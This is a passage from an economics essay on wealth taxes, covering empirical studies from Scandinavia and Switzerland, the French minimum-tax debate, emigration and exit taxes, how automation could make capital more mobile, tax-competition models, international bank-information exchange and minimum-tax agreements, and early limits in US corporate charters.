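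Denmark provides an unusually good test because its wealth tax was high and the government kept wealth records for the whole population. In *Wealth Taxation and Wealth Inequality*, Jakobsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2017) made three comparisons around the tax cuts of 1989–91. They compared households above the tax threshold with those below it. Among those above it, they compared people who gained from the rate cut with people who already paid no tax on an extra krone of wealth because of the income ceiling. They also compared married couples, whose threshold doubled, with single people who were about as rich.

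In this preliminary version, the effects were small. The largest came from the change for couples, which increased their yearly wealth accumulation by about 3 percent. But a later version, *Wealth Taxation and Wealth Accumulation* by Jakobsen, Jakobsen and colleagues, found clear effects within a few years, and larger ones for the very wealthy than for the moderately wealthy. Its model, in which people value leaving money to their heirs, predicted a sizeable long-run effect for the very wealthy. This prediction depends on the model because the Danish data did not cover several decades under the same tax policy.

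The national figures seem to be evidence against a strong effect. The richest tenth of Danes increased their share of wealth from 42 percent in 1985 to 52 percent in 1990, although the 2.2 percent tax was in force for most of that time. This was mainly because house prices fell, and homes make up more of the middle class's wealth. Concentration did not surge after the repeal. The top 1 percent owned about 20 percent of Danish wealth both in the early 1990s and two decades later, while the share of the top 1 percent in the United States rose from about 27 to 37 percent.

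These figures are less reliable for owners who reinvest profits, however. Danish officials stopped recording the value of private companies after 1997, so Jakobsen and colleagues estimated each person's holdings from their dividends. An owner whose private company kept all its profits would appear to own none of it.

Reported wealth responds much more strongly to wealth taxes in Switzerland. In *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxes: Evidence from Switzerland*, Marius Brülhart, Jonathan Gruber and colleagues (2022) used differences in tax rates between cantons and over time, and found that cutting the rate by one percentage point raised reported wealth by at least 43 percent after six years. The tax saved would by itself have raised wealth by only about 6 percent. Using records from two cantons, they attributed about a quarter of the increase to people moving and a fifth to higher house prices.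 Extra saving could explain little of the rest, so they suspected that people had previously failed to declare assets. Undeclared assets are easy to hide because Swiss banks don't report their customers' holdings to the tax office.

Swedish banks, unlike Swiss ones, reported their customers' holdings to the tax authority, and the response to the wealth tax was much smaller there. In *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxes: Evidence from Sweden*, David Seim (2017) looked for taxpayers who reported wealth just below the threshold. His estimates imply that a 1.5 percent tax reduced reported wealth by less than half a percent. This response seemed to come from avoidance and evasion, and he found no sign that people were saving less. The contrast with Switzerland suggests that governments can prevent much of the drop in reported wealth by getting information from banks, although this doesn't solve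 the problem of valuing private companies.

Norwegian studies also provide little evidence that the tax makes people save less. In 2010, Norway adopted a new formula for valuing homes that gave different values to similar houses on either side of certain boundaries, so some households owed more wealth tax than their neighbors. Marius Ring (2020), in *Wealth Taxation and Household Saving*, found that the households with higher bills saved more, mainly by earning more from work. Most of them were only moderately rich, so billionaires may respond differently.

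Marie Bjørneby, Simen Markussen and Knut Røed (2023), in *An imperfect wealth tax and employment in closely held firms*, found that when owners of private Norwegian companies faced a higher wealth tax, their companies went on to hire more people. Norway's wealth tax counts bank deposits at full value but private companies at less, so owners can reduce their tax by moving money into their companies. A wealth tax with such a discount can encourage owners to reinvest.

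The most direct evidence on shares of wealth comes from *Does a Progressive Wealth Tax Reduce Top Wealth Inequality?* (2023), by Samira Marti, Isabel Martínez and Florian Scheuer. They estimated top wealth shares in all 26 Swiss cantons since 1969 and followed them before and after changes in the top wealth tax rate. Cutting that rate by 0.1 percentage points raised the richest 1 percent's share of wealth by 0.9 percentage points after seven years. By their estimate, tax cuts account for about 18 percent of the rise in that share over half a century.

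Lower tax bills alone can't explain an effect of that size. A cut of 0.1 percentage points leaves an owner about 0.7 percent richer after seven years. If the top 1 percent own 40 percent of the wealth, this would raise their share by less than 0.2 percentage points. The rest must come from changes in how much people save, what they report or where they live. Brülhart and colleagues' results make reporting and residence the more likely explanations. For example, a millionaire who moves to a neighboring canton raises that canton's top wealth share without becoming any richer.

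None of these studies isolates people who reinvest everything. Such owners can't offset a tax by saving more and don't want to spend, so a tax that reached all their assets would reduce the annual growth of their fortune by the full tax rate. After ten years, a 2.2 percent tax would leave the fortune about 20 percent smaller than it would have been without the tax. But a tax might not reach all their assets, and in most of Europe wealth taxes didn't.

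### Historical rates and the rate for a cap

Without exemptions, the top wealth tax rates in Denmark and Spain would have been roughly high enough for a cap if owners earned a 5 percent return. The Spanish region of Andalusia charged just over 3 percent. If owners earned 30 percent, a cap would require a 15 percent tax, six times Spain's national rate. No European reform shows how owners would respond to a tax that high.

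The OECD advises countries to keep wealth tax rates low, especially if they also tax income from capital, and to exempt active businesses under strict conditions. This is reasonable for a government that wants some revenue without discouraging investment, but the exemption would leave out most of what a reinvestor owns. A tax meant to cap a reinvestor's wealth would need a high threshold, a high rate above it and no exemption for companies.

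The 2 percent minimum tax debated in France comes closer to this design than the old wealth taxes did. Zucman (2024) originally proposed the minimum for people with more than $1 billion, in *A blueprint for a coordinated minimum effective taxation standard for ultra-high-net-worth individuals*. The French version lowers the threshold to €100 million and would apply to about 1,800 households. It includes their stakes in companies, which often escaped the old tax.

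The proposal sets a minimum, so taxes a household already pays count toward it. The owner of a €1 billion fortune who pays €5 million in other taxes would owe another €15 million, or 1.5 percent of the fortune. Supporters expect the tax to raise €15–25 billion a year, an average of roughly €8–14 million per household, but opponents dispute that estimate.

France's National Assembly, the lower house of parliament, passed a bill to introduce the Zucman wealth tax in February 2025, but the Senate rejected it. When left-wing parties proposed the tax again that October as part of the 2026 budget, the Assembly voted it down by 228 to 172, according to Particle.news' *National Assembly Rejects Zucman Wealth Tax, Intensifying 2026 Budget Standoff*. Most of the opposition came from the far-right National Rally, the centrist parties and the conservative Republicans.

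The Assembly also rejected a Socialist compromise that would have taxed fortunes from €10 million at 3 percent but exempted innovative and family-owned companies, much as Sweden and Spain had exempted business owners. Bloomberg's *French Lawmakers Reject Wealth Tax Proposals for Budget* (2025) reported that the government opposed both versions, saying that France had never taxed business assets.

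The debate returned a year later with the 2027 budget. On October 16, 2026, the Assembly rejected the 2 percent minimum tax and several proposals to restore the old wealth tax. Philippe Juvin, the Republican legislator who reported on the budget, warned that the courts might strike down a tax on unrealized gains and assets that are hard to sell, according to MoneyVox's *Budget 2027* (2026). He also argued that taxing business wealth would harm innovation. The Socialist Mickaël Bouloux replied that the aim was not to punish the rich but to stop wealth from exempting them from rules that apply to everyone else.

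In early November, the Assembly unanimously rejected the budget bill itself (Euronews, *Budget 2027*, 2026). The Senate's right-wing and centrist majority then voted down both the minimum tax and the return of the old wealth tax (Jacquot, *Budget 2027*, November 24, 2026).

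## Whether owners and their capital leave

Governments often gave the departure of capital as a reason for repealing their wealth taxes. This can mean four things. An owner can emigrate. An owner who stays can move assets abroad, for example by selling shares in local companies and buying foreign ones. A company can move its reported profit by having its branch in a high-tax country pay large fees to a branch in a low-tax country. And an investor can keep an existing factory but build the next one abroad.

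| What leaves | Taxes it can defeat | Taxes that still apply |
|---|---|---|
| The owner | Wealth, inheritance and personal income taxes | Taxes on companies and property in the country |
| Existing assets | Taxes on assets located in the country | Wealth tax on residents' worldwide assets |
| Reported profit | Taxes on company profits | Wealth tax on residents' shares; taxes on buildings and equipment |
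| New investment | Future taxes on profits and equipment | Wealth tax on residents' worldwide assets |

If the tax office can find the assets, a wealth tax meant to cap a reinvestor's share therefore depends mainly on whether the owner stays. A tax on companies or machines depends instead on whether investment stays.

### How many owners leave

The most detailed evidence on owners comes from Scandinavia. *Taxing Top Wealth* (Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues, 2025) links Swedish records of wealth, migration and company ownership. Sweden repealed its wealth tax in 2007, only months after an unexpected election result, so owners had little time to plan for the repeal. The paper compares the richest 2 percent of Swedes, who had paid the tax, with those in the top 20 percent but below the top 10, who had not.

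Even before the repeal, only about 0.2 percent of Sweden's richest tenth emigrated each year, and 0.34 percent of its richest thousandth. The repeal reduced departures among the richest 2 percent by 30 percent. Danish owners responded about as strongly to Denmark's tax cuts, even though Denmark taxed business assets and Sweden exempted most of them.

With an extra percentage point of wealth tax, a country loses about 0.22 percent of its wealthy taxpayers each year, counting both departures and arrivals. These losses add up, but other people become rich and replace some of those who left. Jakobsen and colleagues estimate that the number of wealthy taxpayers would eventually be about 2 percent lower, or about eight years of losses.

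When a wealthy owner left Sweden, employment in the owner's companies fell by a third, mainly because some of those companies closed. But other firms absorbed 45 percent of the closed companies, and the employees' earnings fell by only about 4 percent. An extra percentage point of wealth tax would reduce employment across the economy by 0.02 percent, investment by 0.07 percent and value added (what firms produce minus what they buy from other firms) by 0.10 percent. Of each extra dollar the tax would raise if nobody reacted, the state would lose 22 cents because people left and another 54 cents because people who stayed saved less, avoided the tax or evaded it.

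These effects are small for a tax of about 1 percent, but a cap could require a much higher rate. Sweden's repeal lowered the average tax on the richest 2 percent by only about 0.5 percent of their wealth a year. The study also covers only tax cuts, and people may react differently to increases. If the response grew in proportion to the rate, a 15 percent tax would drive away more than a quarter of wealthy taxpayers. It could well grow faster, because leaving home doesn't get harder as the tax rises. Someone who would pay $5 million a year to avoid moving might move if the tax were $150 million.

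The advantage of leaving also compounds. At a 5 percent return, a reinvestor who leaves to avoid a 2.5 percent tax is 27 percent richer after ten years than one who stays and pays it. At a 30 percent return and a 15 percent tax, the one who leaves is more than three times as rich.

Counting taxpayers can be misleading too, since a millionaire and a billionaire each count once. A cap on the largest fortunes could fail if only a few dozen people left. However, Sweden and Denmark are small countries with low-tax destinations nearby, and Jakobsen and colleagues suspect that fewer people would leave a large economy such as the United States.

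### Madrid and the tax deals for rich foreigners

People move more readily within their country than out of it. When Spain restored its wealth tax in 2011, Madrid's regional government gave residents a credit that reduced their bill to zero. Someone with €3 million could save up to about €9,400 a year by moving there. By the sixth year, Madrid's wealthy population had grown by 7.5 percent and that of the other regions had shrunk by 1.7 percent, according to *Wealth Tax Mobility and Tax Coordination* (Agrawal, Foremny and Martínez-Toledano, 2024). The paper's estimates imply that people responded to tax differences more than four times as strongly as in Scandinavia. The movers also took their income tax with them, which cost the other regions six times as much as the lost wealth tax.

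Regional tax authorities found that some of these people had falsely claimed to live in Madrid. A person with homes in two regions can easily misreport where they spend most of the year. Agrawal and colleagues warn against applying their results to moves between countries.

Foreigners also move more readily than natives. *Taxation and Migration* (Kleven, Landais and colleagues, 2020), a review of research on income taxes, reports that when high earners in Denmark could keep 1 percent more of their income after tax, the number of foreigners among them rose by 1.6 percent and the number of Danes by 0.02 percent.

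Switzerland lets rich foreigners who don't work in the country pay tax on their living expenses instead of their income and wealth. This would suit a reinvestor especially well, because the tax bill can stay small while the fortune grows. Several cantons abolished the arrangement between 2010 and 2014. Baselgia and Martínez (2023), in *Behavioral Responses to Special Tax Regimes for the Super-Rich*, followed the people on a Swiss magazine's annual list of the 300 richest. Within five years of ending the arrangement, these cantons had about 30 percent fewer super-rich foreigners than they would otherwise have had. Swiss-born people on the list, who had never qualified for the arrangement, did not respond to the change.

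The response was milder in Britain, where fewer than 3 percent of the people affected left in the year after the country limited its own tax breaks for residents with foreign income, according to a study cited by Baselgia and Martínez. Many of those affected had jobs in Britain, while the foreigners in Switzerland could not work there under their tax arrangement.

### Norway after 2022

Norway is the clearest recent case of native-born owners leaving after a tax increase. In 2022 a new government raised the wealth tax from 0.85 to 0.95 percent and added a 1.1 percent rate on wealth above 20 million kroner, or about $2 million. It also raised the tax on dividends from 31.6 to 35.2 percent. *Curbing Tax Flight* (Blandhol 2025) compares households worth more than 100 million kroner with households worth 15 to 25 million, whose average wealth tax rate hardly changed. The emigration rate of the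 richer group rose from 0.2 percent a year to more than 2 percent in 2022, while the other group's rate did not change significantly.

If the wealth tax alone caused this increase, each extra percentage point of tax raised the share of households leaving each year by about seven percentage points, compared with 0.17 in Sweden. But the two figures describe different groups, since the richer Norwegian households had far more money than most of the top 2 percent in Sweden. The Norwegian figure also covers only the first year, when people who had already been thinking about leaving may have left all at once.

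Owners also had reasons to leave besides the wealth tax. *Wealth tax the debate continues*, in Tax Journal, attributes the departures mainly to the taxation of capital gains. Norway used to cancel an emigrant's tax on unsold shares after five years abroad. Switzerland, the most popular destination, has a wealth tax but generally doesn't tax private capital gains. Norway's five-year rule was much older than the jump in departures, which weakens this explanation. But the rule became more valuable when the government raised the tax on dividends and gains, and some owners may have hurried to use it before the government ended it.

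Few people were involved. Eighty-two rich Norwegians with a combined 46 billion kroner left in 2022 and 2023, according to Finance Ministry figures reported by Bloomberg and quoted by the Center for Freedom and Prosperity, which campaigns for low taxes. More than 70 of the 82 went to Switzerland. Most people who pay the wealth tax are far less rich and seldom leave. They make up 10 percent of the population but were at most 3.3 percent of each year's emigrants between 2015 and 2022, according to the Cato Institute's *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxation*.

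Norway's wealth tax raised 27 billion kroner in 2022 and an estimated 34 billion in 2025, according to The Local's *How Norway's wealth tax drove out the rich without breaking the bank* (2025). Ara's *The wealth tax in Norway* (2026) treats the increase as a sign that relatively few of the super-rich left. But a tax with so many payers can raise more money even as the largest owners escape it. BNN Bloomberg's *Norway’s lesson for Europe on wealth taxes* (2025) reports that 105 of the 400 richest Norwegians on one magazine's list now live abroad or have transferred wealth to relatives who do. That count includes people who left before 2022 or for reasons other than the tax.

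Using an economic model, Blandhol predicts that the 2022 reform will eventually reduce wealth tax revenue by more than 80 percent and output by 1.3 percent. The revenue forecast relies heavily on how people behaved in 2022, the last year in her data, so it could be much too pessimistic if the departures came in a single burst.

Her model also shows how a wealth tax could work against a cap. Many owners who emigrate keep their Norwegian companies. These companies' revenues fall by about 13 percent relative to companies whose owners stay, but the emigrants pay less tax and can accumulate wealth faster. A tax intended to limit an owner's share of Norway's capital could therefore increase that share if the owner emigrates.

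Personal ties keep many people from leaving. Borger Borgenhaug, a real estate tycoon who moved to Lucerne in 2022, told Reuters that he missed his grandchildren. Trustees may be able to move a perpetual fund's legal home without anyone leaving their family, so studies of people are probably a poor guide to how such funds would respond.

### Taxing people who leave

An exit tax treats emigrants as if they had sold their shares just before leaving. Norway charges 37.84 percent on gains above 3 million kroner. A founder whose shares cost almost nothing and are now worth 100 million kroner would owe about 37 million.

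Norway's exit tax is especially important for owners who leave profits in their companies. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Response to the request for information on the Norwegian exit tax rules* (2025) explains that shareholders pay tax on these profits only when they receive dividends or sell their shares. Without the exit tax, an owner could let gains build up for decades, emigrate and then sell without paying Norwegian tax on them.

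Norway has tightened its exit tax rules twice in recent years. According to BDO's *Norway national budget 2025 makes amendments to exit tax rules*, people who left before November 29, 2022 could have the tax waived after five years abroad, while those who left after that date could postpone payment until they sold their shares. Since March 2024, emigrants have had at most twelve years to pay, but the state cancels the tax on shares they still own if they return within that time (KPMG, 2025).

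European law prevents Norway from insisting that owners pay its exit tax as soon as they leave. The Court of Justice of the European Union has ruled that a country may calculate the tax when a person leaves but must let that person pay later, possibly with interest. It has accepted installments over five years in one case and ten in another, both involving companies. In June 2025, the authority that supervises Norway's compliance with European market rules asked the government to explain its exit tax, and the Norwegian Ministry of Finance replied that the tax is lawful.

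Because an exit tax is a single charge, it becomes a weaker deterrent as the yearly tax rises. For a founder whose whole fortune is unrealized gain, Norway's exit tax costs about as much as 19 years of a 2.5 percent wealth tax, but only about three years of a 15 percent one. Postponing payment without interest would weaken the exit tax further. An owner earning 30 percent a year could set aside less than 2 percent of the fortune on departure and pay the whole bill from it twelve years later.

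In Blandhol's model, a much smaller exit tax of 1 percent of a company's market value keeps enough productive owners in Norway that the wealth tax increase raises output instead of lowering it. But an owner escaping a 2.5 percent wealth tax would recover that 1 percent in about five months, so a government that wanted a cap would need a much larger exit tax.

Governments can also keep taxing people after they leave. Norwegians normally remain liable for three years, but a treaty can end that liability immediately for those who move to Switzerland. Sweden's inheritance tax still applied to people who died within ten years of emigrating, and Jakobsen and colleagues think this gave people little reason to emigrate to avoid it. The Swedish wealth tax also covered assets that emigrants kept in the country, but officials enforced that rule weakly.

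The United States taxes its citizens' income wherever they live. A wealth tax that did the same would reach an American founder in Monaco unless the founder gave up citizenship, which the government could make subject to an exit tax. The government would also need information about assets held abroad. Trammell and Patel note that in 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30 percent tax on payments from America if they did not report their American customers, a threat that a small country could hardly make.

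Another approach is to backdate residence. If a parliament passes a one-time levy in November on everyone who lived in the country the previous January, nobody can avoid it by leaving in December. But owners who expect another levy may leave before anyone proposes it, and courts may object to a retroactive tax.

### Why automation could make capital more mobile

Trammell and Patel expect investment moving abroad to be a bigger problem than owners leaving. Most people care more about where they live than where their machines are, so a tax on capital can send investment abroad long before many owners emigrate. Trammell and Patel give three reasons why full automation would strengthen this effect.

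The faster investors' capital grows, the sooner they can shift its balance between countries by redirecting new investment. Suppose an investor has the same amount of capital in two countries with equal taxes and reinvests all the returns. One country then raises its tax, and the investor puts all new investment in the other. Once the investor's total capital has grown by half, the low-tax country has twice as much of it as the high-tax country. If growth is continuous at a yearly return r, this takes ln(1.5)/r years, or about eight years at a 5 percent return and five months at 100 percent.

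This assumes that existing machines never wear out. If they lose value at a yearly rate δ and the investor puts the replacements in the low-tax country too, the time falls to ln(1.5)/(r + δ). Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that the processors used for AI lose 30 percent of their value each year.

| Yearly return after depreciation | If machines don't wear out | If they lose 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
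| 5% | 8 years | 14 months |
| 30% | 16 months | 8 months |
| 100% | 5 months | 4 months |

AI hardware could therefore shift between countries quickly even if returns stayed at today's levels. A government that raised a tax might see little change in the first months, then find that most replacement chips had gone to other countries.

Trammell and Patel's second reason is that factories and data centers would no longer have to be near skilled workers. Their third is that new technology may let companies operate large amounts of capital in international waters or outer space, where no country has jurisdiction.

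An owner who moves capital abroad but stays at home can still be subject to a wealth tax on worldwide assets. If a Norwegian moved every investment to the Persian Gulf, Norway could still tax the shares. But it would have fewer assets within its borders to seize if the owner refused to pay, and it would lose the taxes it had collected from the machines and the companies that ran them.

Data centers are also harder to place than the two-country example implies. They need a lot of electricity, cooling, permission to build and a steady supply of chips. Trammell and Patel note that American firms are building data centers in the United Arab Emirates and other Gulf states because of the oil there, not the local workforce. Owners can move investment out of a country or keep it there depending on the energy available.

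A shortage of electricity gives a government some room to tax, though not much. Suppose that moving a data center to another country would mean waiting an extra year for electricity, while the owner's money earned nothing. The wait would cost the owner one year's return, as much as two years of a tax that takes half the return, as a cap might. The owner would do better to move if the tax seemed likely to last more than two years, whether the return was 5 percent or 30 percent.

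A government could instead tax the land and natural resources that data centers need, since owners can't take these abroad. But Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources account for only about 5 percent of world income. A tax couldn't take more than the income from these resources without making them worthless to own, so it would raise too little to cap fortunes that came mostly from machines.

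Export controls could restrict movement more directly. A country that controls part of the chip supply can require companies to get a license before they ship advanced chips abroad, and it could refuse licenses for data centers in tax havens. The United States already restricts chip exports to some countries, though for national security reasons. Most countries supply nothing essential to chipmakers, so majorities there could not use export controls to keep AI capital from leaving.

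## Agreements between governments to tax mobile capital

If every country taxed capital at the same rate, owners would save no tax by moving it. Governments therefore have a reason to agree on a common rate, but each can gain by charging slightly less than the others.

Economists usually explain this with a model that George Zodrow and Peter Mieszkowski, and separately John Wilson, published in 1986. In the model, capital moves to wherever it earns the most after tax, while workers and land stay where they are. Each government taxes the capital inside its borders to pay for public services and ignores the harm its tax cuts do to other countries.

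In a simple version, countries A and B are identical and share 200 units of capital. Their governments care only about revenue, and each percentage point of difference between their yearly tax rates moves 10 units to the country with the lower rate. Both start at 15 percent and then take turns choosing the rate that raises the most money.

| | Rate in A | Rate in B | Revenue in A | Revenue in B |
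|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 15% | 15% | 15 | 15 |
| A cuts its rate | 12.5% | 15% | 15.6 | 11.3 |
| B responds | 12.5% | 11.25% | 10.9 | 12.7 |
| End | 10% | 10% | 10 | 10 |

At 10 percent, neither government can gain by changing its rate alone, because a further cut would lose more revenue on the capital it already has than it would raise from the capital it attracts. Both now collect a third less than they did at the start. If capital were four times as responsive, so that each percentage point moved 40 units, they would stop cutting at 2.5 percent. The rate approaches zero only as capital becomes perfectly mobile, which is why the effects of automation on mobility matter so much.

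Real governments may stop cutting taxes on capital sooner. They can tax the extra profit that companies earn from a particular location, such as one with cheap electricity. If they have few other sources of revenue, they may also accept losing some capital to keep schools and hospitals open.

Small countries gain the most from low rates. Suppose a small country has 10 units of capital, a large one has 190, and both tax capital at 15 percent. If the small country cuts its rate to 10 percent and attracts a tenth of the large country's capital, its revenue rises from 1.5 to 2.9. If the large country made the same cut, it would lose 9.5 in revenue on its own capital and gain at most 1, even if it attracted all of the small country's capital. US states have competed for corporations and trusts in a similar way.

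### Sharing bank information

A government can avoid part of this competition by taxing its residents on everything they own, wherever it is. To do that, it needs information from other countries. Before the recent reforms, owners failed to declare more than 90 percent of the financial wealth they held offshore, according to Parrinello (2026), in *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?*

In 2014, governments agreed on the Common Reporting Standard, which requires banks to identify accounts that belong to foreign residents and report the balances and income to their own country's tax authority. That authority sends the information to the owners' home countries every year. Previously, a tax office that wanted this information had to ask about a particular person and give grounds for suspicion. By 2026, 126 jurisdictions had signed up, according to Euronews.

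The best evidence that exchanging bank information helps governments collect tax on offshore wealth comes from Denmark. In *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World*, Boas, Johannesen and colleagues matched every report that foreign banks sent to Denmark with Danish tax records. They estimate that the exchange closed about 70 percent of the gap between the tax owed on offshore wealth and the tax paid, mostly because people brought money home.

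*Global Financial Transparency and Offshore Wealth Accumulation* (Alstadsæter, Johannesen and colleagues, 2026) studies new transfers from Norway to tax havens. Before governments committed in 2013 to exchanging information on financial accounts, households paid about 7 percent less tax and reported 19 percent less financial wealth after making a large transfer. After 2013, both declines were about 1 percent or less, too small to distinguish from zero. Newly rich Norwegians also became much less likely to send money to havens. They set up more holding companies but didn't use them to send more money to havens. Some may have switched from illegal evasion to legal ways of postponing tax, which would suit an owner who reinvests.

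Godar and Vergara (2026), in *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency*, report that offshore wealth stayed at around 7 percent of the world's household financial wealth from 2001 to 2023. But the share of it that tax offices can see has changed. Boas, Collin and colleagues, in *Did Automatic Exchange of Information End Bank Secrecy?*, estimate that the standard for automatic exchange of information covers between 38 and 93 percent of offshore wealth, depending on the country.

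The largest gap is the United States, which receives information about its citizens' foreign accounts under its own law but sends much less in return. American banks don't have to identify the people behind an account in a company's name. Godar and Vergara note that Latin Americans hold an estimated 44 percent of their offshore wealth in the United States.

Banks elsewhere don't have to report the owners of active businesses either, because the rules treat factories and offices as hard to move. A reinvestor who owned an automated factory through a private foreign company could therefore go unreported. Parrinello also describes a bank on the Isle of Man that left other firms, some of them owned by the bank's own customers, to report 81 percent of the wealth that customers from participating countries held there.

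### The minimum tax on companies

Governments can also agree on a minimum tax rate. In 2021, more than 135 countries agreed to Pillar Two, a 15 percent minimum tax on the profits of large multinational companies. The minimum applies separately in each country where a company operates.

Suppose a German company earns $100 million in a haven that taxes profits at 5 percent. The haven collects $5 million, which is $10 million less than the 15 percent minimum requires. The haven can collect this top-up itself. If it doesn't, Germany can collect it from the parent company. If Germany had not adopted the rules, other countries where the company operates could collect it instead.

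In the example of the two countries, a lower rate attracted capital because owners kept the tax that the government gave up. Under the minimum tax, the company pays $15 million whether or not the haven collects the top-up. A haven that forgoes the top-up gives $10 million to another government and attracts no companies, so it does better to collect the money. The agreement can therefore work without the haven's consent, as long as enough large countries take part.

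The top-up tax works less well when a large country refuses to accept it. In 2025, the US Congress considered raising taxes on investors from countries that applied the top-up to American companies. That June, the G7 countries agreed to exempt US-based companies from top-ups by foreign governments on profits earned outside those governments' territory. According to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026), the official reason was that American law already taxes these companies' domestic and foreign profits adequately. The wider group of countries adopted the exemption in January 2026.

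EY (2026) explains that US-based companies must still pay a top-up tax to any country that charges one on profits earned there. Alvarez & Marsal (2026) expect these domestic top-ups to become the main way of enforcing the minimum. But a haven that abolished its top-up could again offer American companies a lower rate, at least down to whatever the United States charges on their foreign profits. Since most leading AI companies are American, the exemption covers much of the capital that voters might want to cap.

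The minimum tax of 15 percent of profits was never close to a cap, which would take half of a reinvestor's return if other owners saved half of theirs. The rules also exempt profit equal to a set percentage of the value of the buildings and equipment a company has in a country. The exemption will be 5 percent from 2033. At that rate, a data center that earned 5 percent on its book value would owe no top-up tax, but one that earned 30 percent would owe it on most of its profit.

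### A minimum tax on billionaires

A tax based on where owners live avoids the competition between countries to attract machines. In 2024, as president of the G20, a group of large economies, Brazil commissioned Zucman's original proposal for a 2 percent minimum tax on billionaires' wealth. Zucman estimated that the tax would apply to about 3,000 people and raise $200–250 billion a year.

He did not think every country had to join. Participating governments could charge strong exit taxes and collect some of what other countries left untaxed, as they do under the minimum tax on companies. Collecting this tax from people is harder than collecting it from companies. A multinational has branches and customers in many countries, so some participating government can usually make it pay. But a billionaire living in a tax haven might own nothing elsewhere except shares, and a government would have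 to find out who owned them before it could tax them.

The G20's finance ministers promised in July 2024 to cooperate on taxing the very rich effectively. But they set no rate and stressed each country's right to decide its own taxes. The United States saw no need for a global agreement.

Governments have since taken the subject to the United Nations, where they are negotiating a convention on international tax cooperation and two further agreements on cross-border services and tax disputes. The sixth round of talks runs from November 30 to December 10, 2026, in Nairobi. Three more will follow in 2027, and the General Assembly is due to receive the text that September, according to *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026). African countries started the process. Only eight countries voted against the terms of the negotiations, but they included the United States, Britain and Japan,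 and the United States has said it will oppose the result.

An early draft, the United Nations' *Co-Lead's Draft Framework Convention Template* (2025), committed governments to detecting and stopping tax avoidance by wealthy people, partly by exchanging more information. Even this commitment met resistance, and Tax Justice Network's *After Nairobi and ahead of New York* (2026) counted 53 occasions on which countries raised sovereignty, 15 of them about the article on wealthy people. In September 2026, Eurodad's *UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2026) listed that article among those that negotiators still had to turn into workable rules.

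The draft also does little to stop countries from undercutting each other's taxes. According to *UN tax convention* (2025), Tax Justice Network's day-by-day account of the talks, the draft doesn't require countries to end harmful tax practices or avoid introducing new ones. In Nairobi, African countries proposed requiring governments to "adopt" measures against such practices instead of merely exploring them, but Switzerland, Mexico, Belgium, Spain and Austria objected.

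### Whether a haven could outgrow its opponents

Other countries can punish today's tax havens with little harm to themselves. A haven with few workers can have only a small economy, however much money passes through its banks, so it depends on its trading partners far more than they depend on it. Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would end their leverage over havens. If machines could run without workers, a low-tax country could attract enough of them to outgrow the rest of the world combined, and might then threaten any government that tried to punish it.

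How soon this could happen depends on returns and on how much reinvestors already own. Suppose reinvestors put all their new investment in one haven that starts with almost no capital, while everyone else saves half their returns and invests at home. The table shows how long the haven would take to hold more capital than all other countries together, assuming that machines don't wear out and nobody pays tax.

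| Reinvestors' share of world capital at the start | 5% return | 30% return |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 184 years | 31 years |
| 50% | 28 years | 5 years |

Governments that acted while reinvestors owned little would have decades to punish a haven, even if reinvestors earned high returns. If governments waited until reinvestors owned half of all capital, they might have only about five years. The UN has spent four years on its tax convention, which African countries proposed in 2022. Both estimates assume that the haven could find enough electricity and chips for all the new machines, so reinvestors' capital would probably grow more slowly.

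Trammell and Patel base their claim partly on work by the researcher Tom Davidson. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), he considers whether a country that leads in AI could do this. He reasons that once output can buy more AI workers and robots, growth may keep speeding up, so a large economy pulls further ahead of a small one. But countries that trade with each other grow more like a single economy, so a country with less than half of world output couldn't outgrow the others if they kept trading among themselves.

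The United States now produces about a quarter of the world's output. Davidson thinks its share could reach about 70 percent if AI gave it an advantage like the one Britain gained from the Industrial Revolution. A large AI power that refused to tax capital may therefore be a greater danger to an agreement than a small tax haven. The exemption from the minimum tax suggests that other governments might give in long before such a country produced half the world's output.

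Supply chains give other countries some leverage over a haven. No country can make advanced chips alone, and a small haven that lost access to them could not replace its machines as they wore out. This leverage weakens as the haven grows. Davidson points out that even if a break in trade temporarily cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, a country that had produced more than half of the total would still produce more than all the others combined.

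He is less sure that a leading country could keep its technology to itself. Its AI companies would want to sell their services abroad, and most of the world's factories and workers are in other countries. He expects companies in places such as Germany to use American AI to build robots at home, where their own governments could tax them. But copying technology would do little to stop a haven that grew by attracting investment, since owners would choose it for its low taxes.

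Large states also share an interest in preserving a tax base. Trammell and Patel expect all countries to have strong reasons to solve the problem of mobile capital together. Those reasons are weaker for a country that expects to attract the capital, as the country leading in AI might.

Trammell and Patel place their remaining hope, which they call tenuous, in AI itself. Better monitoring could more quickly expose a government that broke an agreement. AI systems could probably trace many owners through chains of companies that tax officials can't follow today. But some of the present gaps exist because governments choose to leave them open. Better software would not make the United States share its banks' records, for example. Parrinello cites research finding that owners brought home up to 73 percent more money from havens that strictly enforced the reporting rules, and showed no response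 where enforcement was weak.

AI might also help governments commit to punishing a haven even when doing so hurt their own economies. They could, for example, give an AI system the authority to impose tariffs automatically on any country that taxed capital below an agreed rate. A haven would then have no reason to expect its trading partners to back down. But the governments would have to set this up while the haven still depended on their trade.

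## Limits in corporate charters and how they disappeared

If owners can move their wealth out of reach of taxes, a government might instead limit the legal forms through which they hold it. The most important of these is the corporation. It can own property in its own name, keep its profits and outlive its founders, and its shareholders usually don't have to pay its debts. Because a corporation exists only if a law creates it, early American legislatures were able to restrict what corporations could do, and they did. Most of the restrictions disappeared during the nineteenth century, first because reformers wanted to open incorporation to everyone and later because states competed for corporations' fees.

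### What a charter could restrict

In the first decades of the United States, a business could generally incorporate only if a legislature passed a law for that one company. This law, called a special charter, could confine the company to one line of business in one town, limit its capital and land, and set a date on which the company would cease to exist. A company also could not buy shares in other companies unless its charter allowed this.

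A Massachusetts act of June 13, 1811 created a company to make cotton and iron goods in Dorchester. The company could own only the property it needed for manufacturing there, up to $50,000 in land and buildings and $100,000 in other property. The act is in the Maine State Legislature's online collection of old laws.

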